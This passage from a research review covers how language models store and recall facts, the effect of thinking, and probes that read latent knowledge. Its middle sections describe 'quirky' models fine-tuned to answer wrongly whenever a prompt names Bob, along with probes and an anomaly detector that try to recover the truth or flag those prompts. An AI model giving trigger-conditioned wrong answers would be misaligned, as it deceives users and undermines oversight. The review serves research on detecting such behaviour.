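| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
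| Encoding failure | no | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

The Gemini 3 models and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts despite having encoded them, and even with thinking they failed to recall 11 to 12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models encode nearly all facts, at least those from Wikipedia, and that their remaining errors are mostly failures of recall.

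They also conclude that a larger model stores more facts but doesn't necessarily have better access to them. Their own figures for the Gemma family suggest that access does improve with size. Of the facts it had encoded, the 1B model recalled 6% directly, the 4B model 24%, the 12B model 37% and the 27B model 47%. Recall failures do become more common as the models grow, but only because the larger models have encoded many more facts.

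### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes four out of four. This difference alone creates a gap between the shares of facts encoded and known. Suppose the passage doesn't help at all, and a model has a 90% chance of passing each task independently. It would then encode 99% of the facts and know 66%, close to GPT-5's 95% and 62%.

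The example exaggerates because real tasks about the same fact are not independent. A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which call for the same answer as the passage. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. With the passage removed but the direction unchanged, it therefore missed at least one question for about one encoded fact in six. This gap is about half as large as the one between the two headline figures.

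### Does the passage give the answer away?

The typical passage is about 100 words long, which provides a lot of help. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which selected the facts, had instructions to reject any answer that a reader could guess from the passage. For example, "South Africa" is a bad choice right after a mention of an airline based in Johannesburg. Only 36% of the candidates passed further checks.

Gemma 3 1B writes fluent English and was given the same passages, but it encoded only 14% of the facts, which suggests that this screening worked. The result is weaker evidence that it worked for large models, because they guess better. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, on multiple-choice questions about events after its release. Blind guessing would score 25%, but the 7B version scored about 33% and the 32B version about 44%, even though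 Ye and colleagues had removed every question that any version could answer without seeing the options.

Correcting for guessing changes the result little for the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to encode 98.1% of the facts. If it correctly guessed half of the facts it had never stored, the correction used for the basketball scores would lower that share to 96%. The true share would be as low as 90% only if it correctly guessed about four out of five. Researchers could measure the guessing rate directly with passages about events after a model's training, much as the birth-year experiment did with invented Nobel laureates.

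A subtler problem is that a passage can turn recall into something closer to recognition. A model may not firmly link Love and Money to Bobby Paterson, but it may loosely associate Paterson with Glasgow, the 1980s and the other three musicians, and together these associations could be enough to produce his name. The fact would then be encoded in the sense defined above, but too weakly for a short question to retrieve it. Davidson and colleagues found such an intermediate state when they trained models on invented facts, and better prompting may not be able to fix it.

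### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, taken from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. They take this to mean that the problem with rare facts is now mostly recall.

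The gap between popular and rare facts is larger for recall (21 percentage points) than for encoding (5 points). But encoding is so close to 100% that its gap could not be large. Rare facts were eleven times as likely as popular ones not to be encoded, and only about 2.4 times as likely to be encoded but not recalled. Testing facts from pages more obscure than Wikipedia's might well show that encoding is still a problem.

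The reverse questions test for the reversal curse, a known weakness in which a model trained on "A is B" can't answer a question that starts from B. A model may encode the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74.0% when it reversed that order. Twelve of the 13 models showed such a gap.

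The gap disappeared when the models had four options to choose from. Nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. If training had stored the link in only one direction, the reverse questions should have been harder in this format too. So the models seem to have the link but struggle to produce its first half. The options may also help by letting a model work in the direction it learned. Given "Love and Money" as an option, it can check whether Bobby Paterson belongs to that band.

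Casual wording, however, made no significant difference in any of the 104 tests Calderon and colleagues ran, after a correction for running so many. The tests compared the two wordings for every model, with and without thinking, in both directions and in both formats. This result is consistent with the early work on rewording, because some sentences in that work were clumsy or ambiguous, while these questions had all passed checks for clarity. The tests also compared overall success rates, so they would show no difference if casual wording helped models recall 50 facts but made them miss 50 others.

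### Thinking on, thinking off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose thinking mode can be switched on and off, so the same parameters answer in both cases. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which has the same four kinds of question as *Inside-Out*. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and computed pass@k.

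Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gain often grew with $k$. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of $k$. If thinking only made the model give its occasional correct answers more often, the pass@k curves with and without thinking should meet as $k$ grows, because enough samples without thinking would include the same answers. In studies of mathematics and programming that compared a base model with a version trained to reason, the curves have usually met. Here they stayed apart up to 100 samples.

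To compare models, Gekhman and colleagues reduced each pair of curves to one number. It is the average relative gain from thinking, with larger values of $k$ counting for more:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k \cdot \dfrac{\text{on}_k - \text{off}_k}{\text{off}_k}}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}$$

Here $\text{on}_k$ and $\text{off}_k$ are pass@k with and without thinking. If $k$ took only the values 1 and 2, and thinking improved pass@1 by 20% and pass@2 by 30%, then $\Omega$ would be $(1 \times 20 + 2 \times 30)/3$, or about 27%. The weaker models gained most by this measure, partly because it uses relative gains. Five extra points are a 50% gain for a model that starts at 10% but a 10% gain for one that starts at 50%.

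About a tenth of the SimpleQA-Verified questions are labeled as needing several steps or some reasoning. Thinking did not clearly help more on these than on the simple ones. The estimate is rough because few questions have these labels, but it counts against the idea that thinking helps mainly by breaking questions into parts.

Thinking could raise pass@k just by making the answers more varied. A model that gives the same wrong answer all eight times without thinking might, with thinking, give two right answers and six various wrong ones. Calderon and colleagues checked for this by counting how many of the eight answers were right. In Gemini and GPT-5 models trained to think, thinking raised both the share of questions with at least one right answer and the share with nearly all answers right, and extra variety can't explain the second increase.

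Gemma 3 has no trained thinking mode, so it was prompted to reason step by step. The 4B, 12B and 27B versions then found a right answer at least once for more questions, but gave it consistently for fewer. GPT-4.1, which also has no such mode, improved slightly on both measures. Prompting a model to think may therefore help it recall facts much less than training it to think does, although these models differ in many other ways.

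### Meaningless filler

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens produced by thinking help Gemini 2.5 Flash regardless of what those tokens say. They replaced each piece of thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. The accuracy of a single answer rose from 0.206 without thinking to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

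The model might answer better in thinking mode just because it had more training in that mode. One control checked this by using the filler sentence only once. The long, repeated filler did consistently better, so the extra computation helps by itself. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and declined at 4,096 and beyond.

One of their examples is the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, though it had only repeated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. The long filler also led to 2018, but the single sentence didn't. This example is rather weak because the two years are adjacent, so a small change could shift the model from one to the other.

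Gekhman and colleagues stress that filler never matches real thinking over the whole pass@k curve, but for a single answer it comes surprisingly close. Scores with real thinking were 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions (they dropped 25 from one set and 39 from the other), so filler accounted for most of the gain on both sets. The content of the thinking seems to matter mainly for answers that turn up only once in many samples.

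### The tenth King of Nepal

Gekhman and colleagues noticed that the thinking mostly consisted of candidate answers and related facts, and seldom included reasoning towards an answer. They suspected that these facts make the right answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming after a similar one in human memory.

To test this, they had another model extract the facts from the thinking and delete any that only restated the question or linked it to either the right answer or the answer Gemini 2.5 Flash had given. Gemini 2.5 Flash then received the question and the remaining facts with thinking off. For comparison, they replaced the facts with a sentence saying that there was no factual information, repeated to the length of the list.

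One question asks for the name of the tenth King of Nepal.

1. With thinking off, the model answered Jitari Malla, which is wrong.
2. With thinking on, it listed ten kings in order and answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev, which is right.
3. The researchers deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and kept the other nine.
4. With thinking off and the nine kings in the prompt, the model answered Birendra.
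5. With thinking off and filler of the same length, it answered Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, who was the seventh.

With the filler, the model got the dynasty right, perhaps by chance, and with the list it got the king right. Across both sets of questions, the model did considerably better with the lists than with filler of equal length. It did better still when the researchers replaced its thinking with the list and left thinking mode on, and on EntityQuestions it matched full thinking with far fewer tokens.

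The example also shows how a list can help without priming anything. Given nine kings in order, the model can rule out those nine names and work out who comes next instead of counting. Some facts may also reveal the answer less directly, because the filter left in statements that mentioned the right answer without connecting it to the question. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every mention of the answer. The lists then helped less, but still clearly more than filler.

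Even the stricter filter can't remove hints that come from the choice of facts. If the model thinks of Birendra early on and then writes about his father and his coronation, those facts point to him even with his name removed. Using only the facts written before the answer first appears would avoid this.

### When the facts are false

When a model primes itself by recalling facts, false ones can also mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 samples of thinking per question, then compared samples whose facts were all true with those that contained at least one false fact.

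| Final answers correct (%) | All facts true | At least one false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4 | 26.4 |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1 | 32.2 |

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared samples within the same question, using only questions with at least ten samples with a false fact and ten without. They plotted accuracy with a false fact against accuracy without one and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where a slope of 1 would mean no effect.

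This evidence is weaker than it looks. With as few as ten samples on one side, some questions will score high there by luck and closer to average on the other side. That alone pulls a fitted slope below 1, even if false facts do no harm. The average difference within questions would be a better measure. Even if false facts and wrong answers occur together within a question, something else could cause both, such as the model confusing two people with the same name. Planting a false fact in otherwise sound thinking would settle whether false facts cause wrong answers.

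Keeping only the samples whose facts were all true would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This is not very practical for answering questions, because the check needs a search engine, which could usually find the answer itself. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding true intermediate facts during training instead.

### Revealing an answer or deriving it

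If thinking reveals stored facts, it should rescue facts that a model has encoded and do little for the others. If it derives answers from other knowledge, encoding should matter less. Calderon and colleagues report that thinking recovers 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that trained thinking models can't recall directly, against at most about 20% of the facts they haven't encoded. The rates for individual models follow from the shares in the five profiles:

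| | Encoded but not recalled directly (% of facts) | Recovered by thinking | Not encoded (% of facts) | Recovered by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.7 | 64% | 4.8 | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.8 | 58% | 1.9 | 16% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39.3 | 52% | 17.2 | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5 | 50% | 7.8 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.1 | 42% | 2.6 | 4% |

Gemini 3 Pro's 16% is based on only about 40 facts that the model failed to encode, of which thinking recovered about six, so the true rate could easily be 5% or 30%. GPT-5 mini's 19% is more reliable because it is based on some 360 facts, but it could still include facts that the model had stored and the passage test missed.

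The difference between the two rates is weaker evidence for recall than it seems. A model that has never stored where Oasis first played probably also knows less about Manchester's clubs, and so has less to derive the answer from. Calderon and colleagues concede this, but prefer recall as the simpler explanation because each of their questions concerns a single fact. The SimpleQA-Verified result is consistent with their explanation, since questions labelled as needing several steps gained no more than the rest.

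Still, thinking lets models combine facts in ways they otherwise can't. *ImplicitHop* (2026) turned thinking off in recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models and asked them questions that join two facts, such as where the author of a certain book was born. The models had stored every fact involved, but they correctly answered only 37 to 64% of these questions, and at most 12% of questions that chained four or more facts. When the facts were in the prompt, they correctly joined up to three of them at least 94% of the time. So a model that writes down a fact while thinking can use it as if a user had supplied it. In the Nepalese king example, the model had stored both the name and the order of the kings, and it counted through them while thinking.

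*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-14B on 1,000 trivia questions and found that about 94% of the difference in their accuracy came from how often the right answer appeared in their thinking. When it appeared, both versions gave it as the final answer 89% of the time. Both also wrote nearly the same number of true related facts, so merely writing more of them would not have closed the gap.

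The paper concludes that post-training makes marginal facts harder to retrieve but does not erase them. This fits the earlier finding that tuned models score lower than their base versions at continuing a list of names and years.

### One token of help

If a stored fact is hard to recall, a small hint should be enough to recover it. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models only the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In tests on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy.

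The first token can reveal much of the answer. If the model has to name a town in Yorkshire and is given "Hal", it can write "Halifax" while knowing almost nothing about the engineer. Consistent with this, the gains were larger when the first token was longer, and they were small in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter.

Sok and colleagues tried to separate the information in the cue from what the model knows. They had a model continue two starts that it had considered equally likely, one from the right answer and one from a wrong answer of the same type. The model continued the right start more confidently, and narrowing the options alone would not explain that difference. Thinking could also correct most of the errors that the cue corrected.

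But the models could not use this by themselves. Having a model try different first characters and pick the best continuation helped little, because it usually picked the one that followed from its own wrong first character. As with the answers that no sample contained, recognising the right first character is easier than finding it.

### Training a model to recall

Developers train models' thinking mostly on mathematics and code. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, suspected that it is therefore poorly suited to recalling facts. Their first evidence came from four models that were already thinking, including GPT-5.2. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the models' accuracy on factual questions by 0.8 points on average, while three of the four got slightly worse at mathematics. Turning thinking off lowered accuracy on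 the factual questions by about 7 points, so nearly all of the benefit of thinking came without the added instruction.

They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The model wrote its own thinking and received a reward only when its final answer was correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, as judged by a grader that allows extra words around the answer.

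| | Before | After training on its own correct answers | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The test questions were not in the training data, but training may still have taught the model what answers to trivia questions tend to be, much as optimised prompts made BERT answer "bishop". The gains are what one would expect if this had happened to some extent. They are 9.9 points on new questions from the same collection, about 2 to 4 points on two other collections, and not statistically reliable on SimpleQA. Training a word-counting classifier on the same questions would show how much accuracy such habits alone can produce.

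After training, the model's thinking doesn't look like a better attempt to remember. Its average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and in many cases the model gave the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt remark that any text that leads the model to recall a fact is the right text, even if it makes no sense as reasoning. The filler experiment supports that view.

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to generate the priming facts. The model receives a question and up to ten related facts, none of which contains the answer, and adds more facts. A frozen copy of the model then answers from the full list, and the model being trained earns a reward if that answer is right. A second stage trains the model to answer directly after thinking. More than half of the added facts were ones that the model did not produce when asked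 for them directly.

They also compared their two-stage training with prompting. On three sets of questions that combine several facts, from the collections used in training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 24.4% by default, 28.9% with a prompt that makes it ask itself follow-up questions, and 33.1% after both stages of training. On four unfamiliar sets, it averaged 27.6% by default, 38.2% with a prompt telling it to recite relevant knowledge first, and 38.9% after the full training, so a good prompt gave this older model almost all of the benefit on those questions. The newer Qwen3-8B has its own thinking mode, and on the same four sets it averaged 39.3% with that mode on and 41.4% after the training.

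### Tracing a fact back to the training data

All these studies use a model's behaviour to infer what it has stored. Ye and colleagues could instead check the training data of OLMo 2, which is public. They counted how often the names of people, places and concepts occur in it and wrote multiple-choice questions about very common names and about names that occur exactly once. The table gives the percentages, without worked examples or thinking, for the models' answers and for a linear probe on their hidden states.

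| | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common names: answers | 86.5 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| Common names: probe | 82.3 | 82.8 | 72.3 |
| Names seen once: answers | 53.6 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| Names seen once: probe | 84.3 | 82.2 | 84.3 |

Ye and colleagues emphasise the 7B model's results for names seen once, where the probe scores 84% and the model's answers score 54%. They take this as a sign that the model stores rare facts but fails to express them. They also warn that the absolute values of the two measures are not comparable. For common names in the table, for example, the 32B model answers correctly 92% of the time while the probe reaches only 72%, which cannot mean that the model expresses more than it stores. The probe's score depends partly on how well right and wrong answers separate, so it doesn't directly measure how many answers the model has.

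The answers themselves are better evidence. The smallest model (7B) scored 53.6% on names that its training data mentioned once, while blind guessing would score 25%. It therefore retained something about many of these names, though some of its success may come from ruling out unlikely options. Five worked examples raised its score to 63.3%. On events after its release, the same kind of prompt raised its score by only two to four points. Examples help much more when the model has relevant knowledge to recall. They made no real difference for the 32B model, so it no longer needed whatever they supplied to the 7B model.

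Asking OLMo 2 to reason step by step didn't help. The 7B model's accuracy on questions drawn from web pages in its training data fell from 70% to 66%, and the 32B model's from 80% to 79%. OLMo 2 has no trained thinking mode, so this agrees with the results for Gemma. The multiple-choice format may also matter. If thinking mainly helps a model find an answer, it should help less when the answer is already listed among the options.

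### Newer models

The models that Calderon and colleagues profiled are no longer the strongest available. The nearest thing to an update is *Blind Men and the Elephant*, in which Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. They searched web pages that developers would normally discard as low quality for obscure facts on which sources disagree. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. The models answered 1,094 questions about such facts without any documents, mostly with thinking on.

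Three of the strongest models, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, gave at least one documented answer and no false one for more than 97% of the questions. This agrees with the claim that such models have stored nearly everything, and the questions covered material more obscure than most of Wikipedia. The models gave both documented answers only about half the time, and Kimi K3 did best with 52%. More thinking helped but didn't eliminate the problem.

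Pan and colleagues interpreted the missing answers as gaps in memory, and found that models were more likely to give both dates when the rarer one appeared in more documents. But a model may remember both dates and give only the one it believes. Asking it whether other sources give a different date could show which explanation is right.

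## Models trained to answer wrongly, and what probes read from them

When a model gives only one of two documented birth dates, nobody can check directly whether it also stores the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to give wrong answers under a condition they choose. They then know what the model could have answered instead, and can test whether a probe finds that answer.

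For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 sets of two-option questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Every prompt names a character, and the model learns to answer correctly when the name is Alice and to follow a rule that is often wrong when it is Bob. For addition, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the true sum by one, so the model learns to accept "45 + 22 = 77" and reject "45 + 22 = 67" when the prompt names him.

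| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum right? | Yes, if the first digit is one too high |
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Yes, if it lies east of Greenwich |
| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains a word from a list of positive words |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | Yes, if it appears in the accompanying passage |

The rules resemble mistakes that a person or a badly trained model might make. They also sometimes give the correct answer, so reversing everything Bob says would not always produce the truth.

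### From Alice's prompts to Bob's

The researchers trained linear probes only on hidden states from Alice's prompts. The model's answers match the truth in those prompts, so a probe can succeed by reading either whether the statement is true or which answer the model is about to give. The two differ in Bob's prompts, so a probe that still picks out the true statements there must be reading something other than the model's upcoming answer.

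To score the probes, Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between Bob's and Alice's performance a probe closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{Alice}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{Bob}}}$$

The best probe recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, because in practice people can only label questions they can answer themselves. Bob's AUC was 0.53, Alice's was 0.87 and the best probe's was 0.79, so the probe recovered about three quarters of the gap. The results varied a lot by subject. The same probe recovered 92% on questions about hemispheres and about whether a review was positive, but only 40% on science questions.

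The best probe used contrast pairs, in which the same question appears once with each possible answer attached. Probes on middle layers usually still tracked the truth when Bob's name was in the prompt, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer instead. Someone who can't check the answers wouldn't notice this, so Mallen and colleagues chose the layer without using any examples from Bob. They took the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as it did at the best layer.

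The later layers still contained information about the correct answer. A probe trained on correct labels from Bob's own prompts scored 0.862 on the last layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice. The difficulty was finding the right direction without those labels.

They also built an anomaly detector that needs no examples of wrong answers. It records the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flags prompts where those outputs form an unusual pattern. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. It did worse where Bob's training had barely changed the model's answers, which suggests that it responds to more than the name in the prompt.

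### What Alice and Bob leave untested

The easiest way to get a right answer from a quirky model is to write "Alice" instead of "Bob" in the prompt. Alice's performance is the ceiling in the formula above, so if the investigator knows about the names, prompting beats the probes here. Probes are useful when nobody knows what triggers the errors.

It is also unclear whether the probes read the truth or Alice's answer. Fine-tuning taught the model what Alice says, and it may compute her answer even when the prompt names Bob. Mallen and colleagues also moved probes trained on Bob's labels to Alice's prompts, and the probes did not switch to the model's output. The model may therefore compute both answers under either name, in which case a probe finds whichever answer its labels match. Making Alice right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones would show whether a probe trained on the easy ones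 tracks her answers or the truth. That would be closer to the SmartVault problem, where the people who supply the labels make mistakes.

The errors were also fairly shallow, since the main experiments changed the models only lightly. Fine-tuning all the parameters instead lowered the best probe's score on the hard test from 76% to 69%. The training did not reward the models for hiding the truth from a probe. Six of the eight models are Pythia models, which have no instruction tuning, so the results may not carry over to chat assistants.

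### A probe without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had earlier proposed a method that uses no human labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. Each question appears twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$).
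2. The model processes both versions, and the method records a hidden state for each.
3. From each "Yes" state it subtracts the average of all "Yes" states, and likewise for "No". Otherwise a probe could simply detect which word comes last.
4. It trains a linear probe to turn each state into a probability $p$ that the version is true, by making this loss as small as possible:

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

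Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" version a probability of 0.9 and the "No" version 0.2. The first term of the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, which is small because the two probabilities nearly add up to one. The second is 0.2², or 0.04, so the total loss is 0.05. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would have zero loss on the first term alone, but the second term raises its loss to 0.25. The probe's final probability of "yes" is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.85.

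Swapping true and false throughout leaves the consistency term unchanged, and the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy, which requires some labels, but they also describe a way to choose without labels.

They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. The averages below leave out one model that had been trained on most of the datasets.

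| Method | Accuracy (%) | Spread across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Prompting with a shifted threshold | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Probe trained on labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

CCS beats plain prompting by 8.4 points, but moving the decision threshold so that the answers split evenly gains 4.4 points on its own. The remaining four points depend heavily on one model, T5, where CCS beats the shifted threshold by 12.7 points. Its average lead across the other four models is about two points, and on RoBERTa it does worse than the shifted threshold. However, CCS is much less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

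Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by opening the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the gap may not mean that UnifiedQA was imitating errors while still representing the right answers. The long, unusual opening may instead have disrupted its output.

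### Bananas, sheds and other people's opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has more than ten words. Such a probe would give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every long question, and the reverse for every short one. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss rates the probe as perfectly consistent and confident even though it tracks only the question's length.

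The proof shows that such a probe could exist, but not that a linear probe could express it or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With the added words, CCS predicted the sentiment no better than chance. Many of its probes distinguished prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Probes that differed only in their random starting values detected different features.

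They then replaced the random words with an opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert and ended the review with "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion and ignored the review. With an instruction-tuned version of T5, the prompt had to repeat her view emphatically several times to produce an equally clear result. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may not represent anyone's opinion, since it could just detect whether the word in Alice's sentence matches the word at the end of the prompt.

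In a third version, the prompt explained that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and showed a few examples, but never stated her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers she would give about companies, while doing well on other topics.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem with any method that looks for consistent beliefs. Representing what different people believe helps a model predict internet text, and a believer in astrology can be as consistent as an astronomer. Such a method may therefore find a person's beliefs instead of the model's own. This is the human simulator problem from SmartVault, but here it arises without human labels.

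The consistency loss may contribute little to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues also tried taking the direction along which the paired hidden states differ most, which gave 70.1% against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree on more questions than their accuracies alone would predict. Both seem to pick up whatever feature is most prominent once the "Yes" and "No" have been averaged out, which on many datasets is the right answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also identifies this as an unstated assumption of CCS.

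In the quirky models, CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions, compared with 75% for the best probe trained with labels. CCS is attractive because it can train on questions nobody can label, but when Mallen and colleagues included Bob's prompts in its training, the figure fell to 15%. It did have the advantage of rarely switching to following the model's output.

Later work looks for consistency among the labels themselves instead of in hidden states. The algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) starts from a few random labels, adds more one at a time, and resolves logical contradictions by choosing the consistent combination that scores best. A character with coherent false beliefs could in principle produce consistent labels too.

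### Where in the answer to look

A probe trained on labelled data can still find the wrong feature unless the labels rule out the alternatives. It also has to read the hidden state at the right token. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer freely and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", earlier work would usually have read the hidden state at the last token. Orgad and colleagues read it at "Hartford", using another model to find the words that give the answer.

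| AUC for detecting errors | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from the logits | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Asking the model if it is right | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

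The signal is already fairly strong before the model writes anything, presumably because the hidden state reflects whether the model can answer this sort of question. It then weakens before peaking at the answer. The advantage over the logits is large for Mistral and small for Llama, where it is 0.04 on trivia and 0.06 on maths.

Orgad and colleagues then tested every probe on every other dataset, ten in all. Most scores were above 0.5, which earlier work had taken as a sign of a general representation of truth. But a score computed from the logits, which needs no training, usually did as well or better. The probes beat it only when transferred between similar tasks, such as from one set of factual questions to another. The scoring was also generous, because it counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7. The rationale was that a reversed signal is still informative, but a user with no labels for the new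 dataset wouldn't know to reverse it.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate notions of truth, one for each kind of skill. Their results fit that view, but would also fit a single notion of truth if each probe partly relies on patterns specific to its own dataset. If wrong trivia answers tend to be long and wrong maths answers short, a probe trained on trivia may rely on length and fail at maths, even if the model represents correctness the same way for both. Visible features of the text had also matched or beaten probes in the logic experiments.

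One of their tests partly avoids this problem. They sampled 30 answers per question and used the probe to choose among them, so spotting hard questions couldn't help, as in *Inside-Out*. The probe improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried, by 30 to 40 points in some categories, and helped most where the model had no preference for the right answer.

### Recall without truth

A probe for wrong answers might instead detect whether the model has any information about the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such probes mostly do this. A model may wrongly guess that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland because it has barely seen her name. But a model that wrongly answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago has plenty of information about him and picks a city that often occurs near his name.

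Cheang and colleagues separated these cases by blocking the model from drawing on the subject's name and measuring how much its output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 errors, 84% were unassociated.

| AUC for telling errors from correct answers (Llama 3 8B) | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
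|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last row is the most damaging for probes. Page views detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probe does, without involving a language model. A probe tested on a typical mix of errors could therefore score highly by detecting how famous the subject is.

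Training the model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, 28% of the questions on which it made associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. Its refusals therefore didn't distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

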